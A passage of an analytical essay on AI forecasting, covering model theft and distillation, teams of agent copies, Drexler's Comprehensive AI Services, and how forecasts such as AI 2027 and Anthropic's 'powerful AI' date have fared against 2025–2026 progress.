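Christiano told Patel that the leading laboratories' security is too weak. If one of them built a very powerful system and delayed releasing it for safety reasons, someone could steal the system or the techniques for building it. The thief would still need chips to run it. A thief with a tenth of the leader's computing power could run about a tenth as many copies, so theft would remove the leader's advantage in ability but not in scale.

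Rivals can also learn from a model's answers without stealing anything. In distillation, a developer trains its own model on the outputs of a stronger one, or uses the stronger one to grade its attempts. Anthropic has repeatedly traced distillation campaigns to Chinese laboratories, but scaling01 found no good way to measure how much the campaigns help. Distillation requires access to the stronger model, so it would become much less useful if the leader stopped releasing its best models.

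Researchers take ideas with them when they change jobs. A 2025 news story by Schiffer, listed in Gwern's *‘AI economics’ directory*, describes Meta hiring top researchers away from OpenAI, whose leadership compared the loss to a burglary. Many ideas also occur to several groups at about the same time, or are easy to work out once a competitor has shown that they work.

Reasoning models are probably the best recent test of how long a new idea stays exclusive. OpenAI released the first ones in September 2024, and according to Epoch AI, the best ECI score began growing nearly twice as fast at roughly the same time. DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, and it scored higher than OpenAI's o1-mini had four months earlier. OpenAI's head start therefore lasted only a few months, even though the idea may have contributed to the faster growth. However, rivals would have had far fewer clues if OpenAI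 had used its models only for its own research instead of selling access to them.

Weaker laboratories can also make up for having fewer chips by using more efficient methods, which Epoch AI describes as the main hope of laboratories with little computing power. DeepSeek did this when it came close to OpenAI with a fraction of the training computation, at least on some benchmarks. *Import AI 465* (Clark, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute found open-weight models were getting closer to the best closed ones in hacking ability. The leader can use the same efficient methods on many more chips, though, so sharing them doesn't necessarily let rivals catch up.

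### Thousands of copies of one model

The 10,000 agents that solved the Navier–Stokes problem could count as one system or as a large organisation. If they ran on the same trained model, they shared its knowledge and weaknesses, and an improvement to that model would reach all of them, which is the reason to count a model and its copies as a single system. But each agent saw only part of the work and had to pass results to the others, as colleagues do.

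Noam Brown told Patel that OpenAI uses teams of agents because one agent would take too long, and nobody wants to wait three years for a response. He also said there isn't yet very good science on how teams of this size behave.

A team of copies could surpass the best human researchers when no copy could do so alone, much as a university department can do more than any of its professors. The first superhuman system may therefore arrive earlier if a team counts as one system. Extra copies help less when the model has a consistent weakness. Epoch AI found that models stick with their first ideas and prefer their own work to better human work. If 10,000 copies shared those weaknesses, they could all favour the same bad idea.

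The number of copies of a model that a company can run also affects who leads. Dwarkesh Patel estimates that the AI workforce inside the leading companies is growing about tenfold a year, because each year their computing power grows four- or fivefold and the computing power needed for a given level of ability falls by two-thirds. At that rate, if OpenAI could run the equivalent of 10 million workers in 2026, it could run 10 billion in 2029, more than the number of people on Earth. Two companies with equally capable models could still be very unequal if one had ten times as many chips.

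A team can also contain different models. OpenAI used an unreleased model to find the Navier–Stokes proof and GPT-6 Astra to verify it. The two models count as one system only if they normally work together as parts of one product.

### Drexler's alternative

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), Eric Drexler, then at the University of Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, questioned whether superhuman AI would be a single mind. He objected that researchers usually imagine such an AI as a rational agent pursuing goals, while real AI systems come out of research and development and perform tasks. He proposed "Comprehensive AI Services", a large and growing collection of systems that together can do whatever people want done.

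In the slides *The Comprehensive AI Services framework* (2019), Drexler argues that research and development is a set of tasks that AI can automate one at a time. As it does, developers get better tools for making AI, and eventually they can produce a new service for any task that needs one. The general ability lies in this process of making services, so no individual service has to be general.

For example, a hospital might use one service to read scans, another to check prescriptions and a third to plan operations. If doctors needed help with a new disease, a development service could build a fourth. Each service might outperform nearly everyone in two of the ten cognitive faculties and fall below the human median in the other eight. Together they could do the hospital's intellectual work better than its staff, although no single system matched a human in all ten.

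In this picture, agents that pursue goals are one kind of product among many. Drexler said at EA Global (2018), an effective altruism conference, that building services was the short path to superintelligence. Under his proposal, superhuman AI could therefore come early, while a single superhuman system might come much later or never.

Large language models don't fit Drexler's picture of specialised systems, because developers have found it worthwhile to train one general model and sell it for very different jobs. He was more accurate about research, which companies are automating piece by piece with systems that still can't do many ordinary jobs. Modern AI products also combine models with search tools, proof checkers and other programs, as a collection of services would.

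The two possibilities overlap when one trained model runs every service. A hospital's four services would then be a single system with four sets of instructions, and a better model would improve all four at once. Drexler's alternative is clearly different from a single system only if the services need separate training.

### Evidence for each picture

A researcher could test the services picture by replacing the specialised parts of a successful AI product with copies of one general model. If performance dropped sharply, and still did when the test was repeated with better general models, superhuman ability would be more likely to come from a collection of specialised systems. If the general model did just as well at the same cost, there would be little reason to keep the parts separate.

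The next few months offer a fairly clear test of the size of the lead. scaling01's 90% range for when Chinese laboratories will reach Mythos Preview's level ends in February 2027 for Moonshot and in April for Z.ai. If neither has reached it by then, the gap is probably widening. If both have, chip controls and unreleased models are still not enough to keep rivals more than about a year behind.

A gap between companies' internal models would be stronger evidence of a single leader than a gap between their released models, because companies use the internal ones for research. Companies could let others measure this gap by publishing when their staff first used each model, as Anthropic did for Mythos Preview. If one company's internal models stayed a year ahead of every rival's while progress accelerated, the first superhuman system could be the only one for some time.

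## How earlier forecasts have turned out

AI is about forty years behind the forecasts of some experts in the 1960s, who thought machines would do all human work by the 1980s. But its measurable abilities arrived ahead of most forecasts from 2025, by several years in mathematics.

### Early dates

In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, wrote that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a man can do, which is roughly the milestone of full automation of labour. In 1958 he and Allen Newell had predicted that a computer would be world chess champion within ten years. It took 39 years, until IBM's Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997.

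In a 2012 study, Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive. More than a third were for a date 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made. Experts and non-experts predicted similar dates, and the predictions that had already failed resembled those whose dates had not yet passed.

This record is weaker evidence against early dates than it seems. Human-level AI doesn't exist yet, so every prediction whose date has passed was too early, and nobody can yet show that a later one is too late. The record would look the same even if such a system were arriving tomorrow. It does show that a distinguished expert's confidence in a date is weak evidence that the date is right.

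### Forecasts from 2025 and 2026

Forecasts about narrower questions can prove too cautious or too optimistic within a year or two. In October 2026 Todd scored a range of these forecasts, including his own, against the previous 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the public underestimated AI most, and AI experts did somewhat better. The heads of AI companies were mostly slightly too optimistic. Things they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months.

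| Measure | Forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics problems) | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026, 97% in 2030 | 40% at the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro (competitive programming) | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% at the end of 2025 |
| 80% time horizon | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
| OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |
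| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | Most forecasters: 4% by the end of 2025 | 5.7% |

Todd's forecasts for the two benchmarks were higher than most people's, so the typical forecaster missed by more than the table shows.

One reason for Todd's errors was that AI progress had sped up in 2024, and in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster pace would last. Todd often forecast a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one, but the new one continued. He had also misjudged how benchmark scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. Someone who expects two more points each year will forecast 10% three years later, but the score will be 32% if it keeps doubling.

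The LEAP panel may have made the same mistake in spring 2026. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, the 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours when the panellists answered. The experts' median forecast for the end of the year was 3.4 hours, the superforecasters' 3.5 and the public's 3. If the horizon doubled every four months, the rate Kokotajlo was already using in April, it would grow from 1.5 hours to six by December. Todd says AI had already passed three hours in April, about when the survey opened. METR publishes its measurements after a model comes out, so the panellists may not have known this.

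Other forecasters did much better on similar questions. In a survey about the year 2025, the median forecast for FrontierMath was 40%, and Epoch AI reports an actual score of 40.7%. Todd and most of the LEAP panel expected the score to be lower than that even a year later. The survey's respondents were too low on computer use (they forecast 60%, and the result was 72.6%) and on hacking challenges (62% against 82%). They were too high on SWE-bench Verified, a test of repairing real software, where they expected 88% and the best model scored 81%. It is fair to say that almost everyone underestimated AI over the past 18 months, but this isn't true of every test or every group.

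Forecasts were most wrong about original mathematics. In December 2024 the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a problem of Millennium Prize rank in about 2054, but it took 21 months. Todd had given it a 7% chance by the end of 2027, because he expected a bigger gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new ideas. The median LEAP expert was closer, with a 60% chance by 2040, but that forecast was for an easier target. Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, was one of the few who predicted the result. He did so in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called his forecast "pure fantasy".

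Forecasts about the economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters had expected no large effects on employment or GDP by now, and there have been none. AI's use at work was only 1.7 percentage points above the usual forecast. Revenue grew faster than superforecasters expected, but Todd's own forecast of $225 billion for the leading companies by the end of 2026 may be too high. People underestimated AI most on problems whose answers a computer can check, and hardly underestimated its effects on the whole economy. This roughly fits Narayanan and Kapoor's account of slow adoption.

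### Grading AI 2027

*AI 2027* is unusually easy to score because its authors described events month by month and attached numbers to many of them. In February 2026, they estimated in the AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that reality was moving at about 65% of the scenario's pace. At that pace, an event the scenario places ten months after publication would take about 15 months.

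The separate scores varied a great deal:

- The best score on SWE-bench Verified in mid-2025 was 74.5%. The scenario had 85%, up from 72% at publication.
- OpenAI's annualised revenue reached about $20 billion, slightly above the predicted $18 billion.
- OpenAI's valuation reached $500 billion in October 2025, four months late.
- The 80% time horizon grew at 1.04 times the pace of a central run of the authors' 2025 model, but at 0.66 times the pace of the curve they had published, which contained an error.

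The overall figure depends on how the authors combined the scores. They averaged within categories first because seven of the 15 predictions were about computing power. Counting every prediction equally would have given a mean of 75% or a median of 84%.

By August 2026 Lifland and colleagues estimated that events were moving at 70–90% of the scenario's pace. They thought its section on early 2026, "Coding Automation", had been very accurate, but that its account of the middle of the year was more of a miss. China had not merged its AI projects into one national effort. Anthropic and OpenAI had probably not reached the security level of the scenario's leading company, since neither was secure against current AI agents. The largest error was in the forecast of public attention to AI, at least on the survey they had chosen to measure it. A commenter on their post pointed out that public attention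 doesn't affect how fast AI's abilities improve. Leaving that measure out would raise the estimated pace.

*AI 2027* also gave its leading company too large a lead. In the scenario, the other companies were three to nine months behind, but the February grading put the gap between the top American companies at zero to two months. The scenario was therefore more accurate about how fast AI would improve than about whether one developer would get far ahead.

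The authors' dates imply that the scenario reaches an Automated Coder about 20 months after publication. At 75% of the scenario's pace, this would take 27 months, until mid-2027, and at 60% it would take 33 months, until early 2028. The calculation assumes that AI will stay behind the scenario by the same proportion, although the estimated proportion rose between February and August.

Progress could be slower than in *AI 2027* and still be as fast as its authors expected. They set the scenario in 2027 because they thought that was the most likely year, but their medians were later. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the authors, suggests reading it as roughly an "80th percentile fast scenario". Lifland's median at publication for a superhuman coder, a slightly more demanding milestone than the AC, was 2030. If an AC does arrive in mid-2027, it will be later than the scenario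 described but earlier than Lifland's median implied.

In both gradings, AI's help with research was among the items furthest behind schedule. One of the graders explained in a discussion at Second Thoughts that this was mostly because the team had lowered its estimate of how much AI was helping when the scenario began. In November, however, Lifland and colleagues calculated from METR's report that AI's contribution to the pace of progress was five months ahead of the scenario. AI's help probably did grow quickly in between, but METR had also seen internal data that the graders lacked in August. The measure went from well behind schedule to well ahead in three months, so it was never precise enough to support a firm grade.

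### Anthropic's date for powerful AI

In March 2025 Anthropic told the US government that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. According to Redwood Research, the company meant a system that would match or exceed Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines, use a computer in every way a remote worker can, and carry out tasks lasting weeks by itself. Millions of copies of it could run at 10 to 100 times human speed.

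To make this prediction testable, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research inferred from the description that the AI could do essentially all AI research without people, do the remote research work of almost any single company in most scientific fields, and automate the vast majority of remote office jobs. Greenblatt proposed calling the prediction false if AI plainly lacked these abilities at the start of July 2027, and put its chance of coming true at about 6%.

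As of early December 2026, the predicted period has begun, and no publicly known system fits the description. AI has met the standard in mathematics, but it fell well short in Epoch AI's tests on real work and in METR's assessment of AI research at Anthropic. Greenblatt had also worked out that, for the prediction to come true, AI would have to make research engineers almost three times as fast by June 2026 and five times as fast by September, and then do virtually all research engineering by December. Anthropic recently reported that Claude leads more than a quarter of the company's research and development, which is far short of the December condition.

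Anthropic's prediction will therefore probably fail, but Greenblatt was too cautious. He expected that by early 2027 AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a skilled person one day. The METR trend he relied on implied a 50% horizon of 16 hours at the end of 2026, but in METR's November tests the best models reached about 40 hours, a working week. The two figures come from different sets of tasks. If they are comparable, AI was about nine months ahead of that trend. At the doubling time Greenblatt expected, about 170 days, the horizon would not have reached 40 hours until August 2027.

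In the same month, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a related prediction that AI would be writing 90% of code in three to six months and all of it within a year (Fore, *Tech leaders at Anthropic, IBM, and Meta warn that AI is coming*, 2025). Redwood Research's *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* judged the first part wrong even if he meant only code at Anthropic. More than a year after the prediction, Anthropic reported that Claude was writing over 80% of the company's new code. The share of code written by AI is also a poor measure of progress. In autumn 2025, AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's engineers added, but the engineers reported working only 20–40% faster.

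Both predictions fit Todd's finding that company leaders are too early by a factor of one to three. March 2025 to January 2027 is about 22 months, and multiplying that by one to three gives a range for powerful AI of January 2027 to September 2030. Todd derived the rule from much shorter predictions, so this range is only a rough guide. Even so, its late end is two decades before the LEAP panel's median for AGI.

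### Dates that moved out and back

The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* lists its forecasters' median dates for TED-AI going back to 2018. The April 2026 row below comes from subtracting the shift of about a year and a half that Kokotajlo and colleagues reported.

| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median for TED-AI | Lifland's median for TED-AI |
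|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025 | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both forecasters moved to later dates during 2025, as did many others. Lifland cited corrections to the group's model and METR's experiment in which AI slowed programmers down. Wiblin (2026) recalls that OpenAI's first reasoning models led people to expect transformative AI soon, and that opinion then shifted even further the other way in the second half of 2025. In Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025), Greenblatt lowered his estimate of the chance of fully automated AI research by the start of 2029 from 25% to 15%. He had thought that larger training runs might bring a sudden jump in 2025, and none came. At the 170-day doubling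 time, METR's horizons would reach two weeks around the start of 2028. At the current doubling time, they would reach two weeks by about March 2027, starting from the level METR measured in November 2026.

Newspapers made the change in early 2026 look larger than it was. Several compared the year Kokotajlo had thought most likely with a later median, or presented Lifland's settings in the group's online model as Kokotajlo's opinion. Measured by medians for the same milestone, Kokotajlo's forecast had moved by about two and a half years.

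The group then quickly reversed course and moved its forecasts for an AC earlier. Between January and August 2026, Kokotajlo's median went from late 2029 to mid-2028 and then to November 2027, while Lifland's went from early 2032 to mid-2030 and then to January 2030. In November, the group gave TED-AI a 35–65% chance of arriving before 2028, which implies medians around the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's forecast was roughly back to where it had been before *AI 2027* came out.

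It is reasonable for a forecast to move in both directions, because good forecasters respond to new evidence and shouldn't be able to tell in advance which way it will move them. Lifland's forecasts before 2025 are more worrying, because his median moved earlier at every step, from 2060 to 2031. He says he had discounted early dates because he assumed that people interested in AI are biased towards them. Someone whose date keeps moving the same way is probably giving too little weight to each new piece of evidence. The reversal in 2025 and 2026 is also a concern. When a median for an event a few years away moves by two or three years and back within 20 months, the evidence at any one time can't have narrowed down the date very much.

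### What a good short-term record is worth

A good record on next year's benchmarks would be more useful if some forecasters were reliably more accurate than others. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reviews a tournament held in 2022. The most and least accurate groups differed by only 0.18 standard deviations, which could be due to chance. Individual forecasters also did no better than two simple rules, assuming no change and extending the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about unlikely events or things that change slowly. Extending the trend would also have done well on AI in 2026, provided one chose the faster trend.

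Forecasters who underestimated AI progress in 2025 may well be expecting human-level AI too late, but we can't tell from the recent record by how much. The LEAP experts' median forecast was that AGI, if it comes this century, would arrive in 24 years. If it takes half that time, it will arrive in 2038. The researchers surveyed in December 2024 expected a great mathematical result to take about 17 times as long as it did, and the same correction would bring AGI forward to autumn 2027. If the AGI forecast needs little or no correction, like the economic forecasts, the date stays near 2050.

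The choice between these corrections depends on what the milestone requires. LEAP's AGI has to be on sale and cover nearly all the tasks in every office job, so it is more like the slow-moving economic measures than like FrontierMath. A Superhuman AI Researcher needs no customers, and a computer can check much of its work, so there is a better case for moving its date much earlier. That case is incomplete because AI research also needs judgement, and nobody made a forecast about AI's judgement in 2025 that can now be scored as precisely as a benchmark forecast.

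Near-term results are also weak evidence about a long-term disagreement when both sides expected them. People who expect human-level AI early and people who expect it late could extrapolate the same trends for a year and still disagree about whether automated research would later speed up progress. That may be why Epoch AI found the two groups about equally accurate in their forecasts for 2025. Forecasts for 2027 will be a better test, because Kokotajlo and Erdil expect very different things to happen that year.
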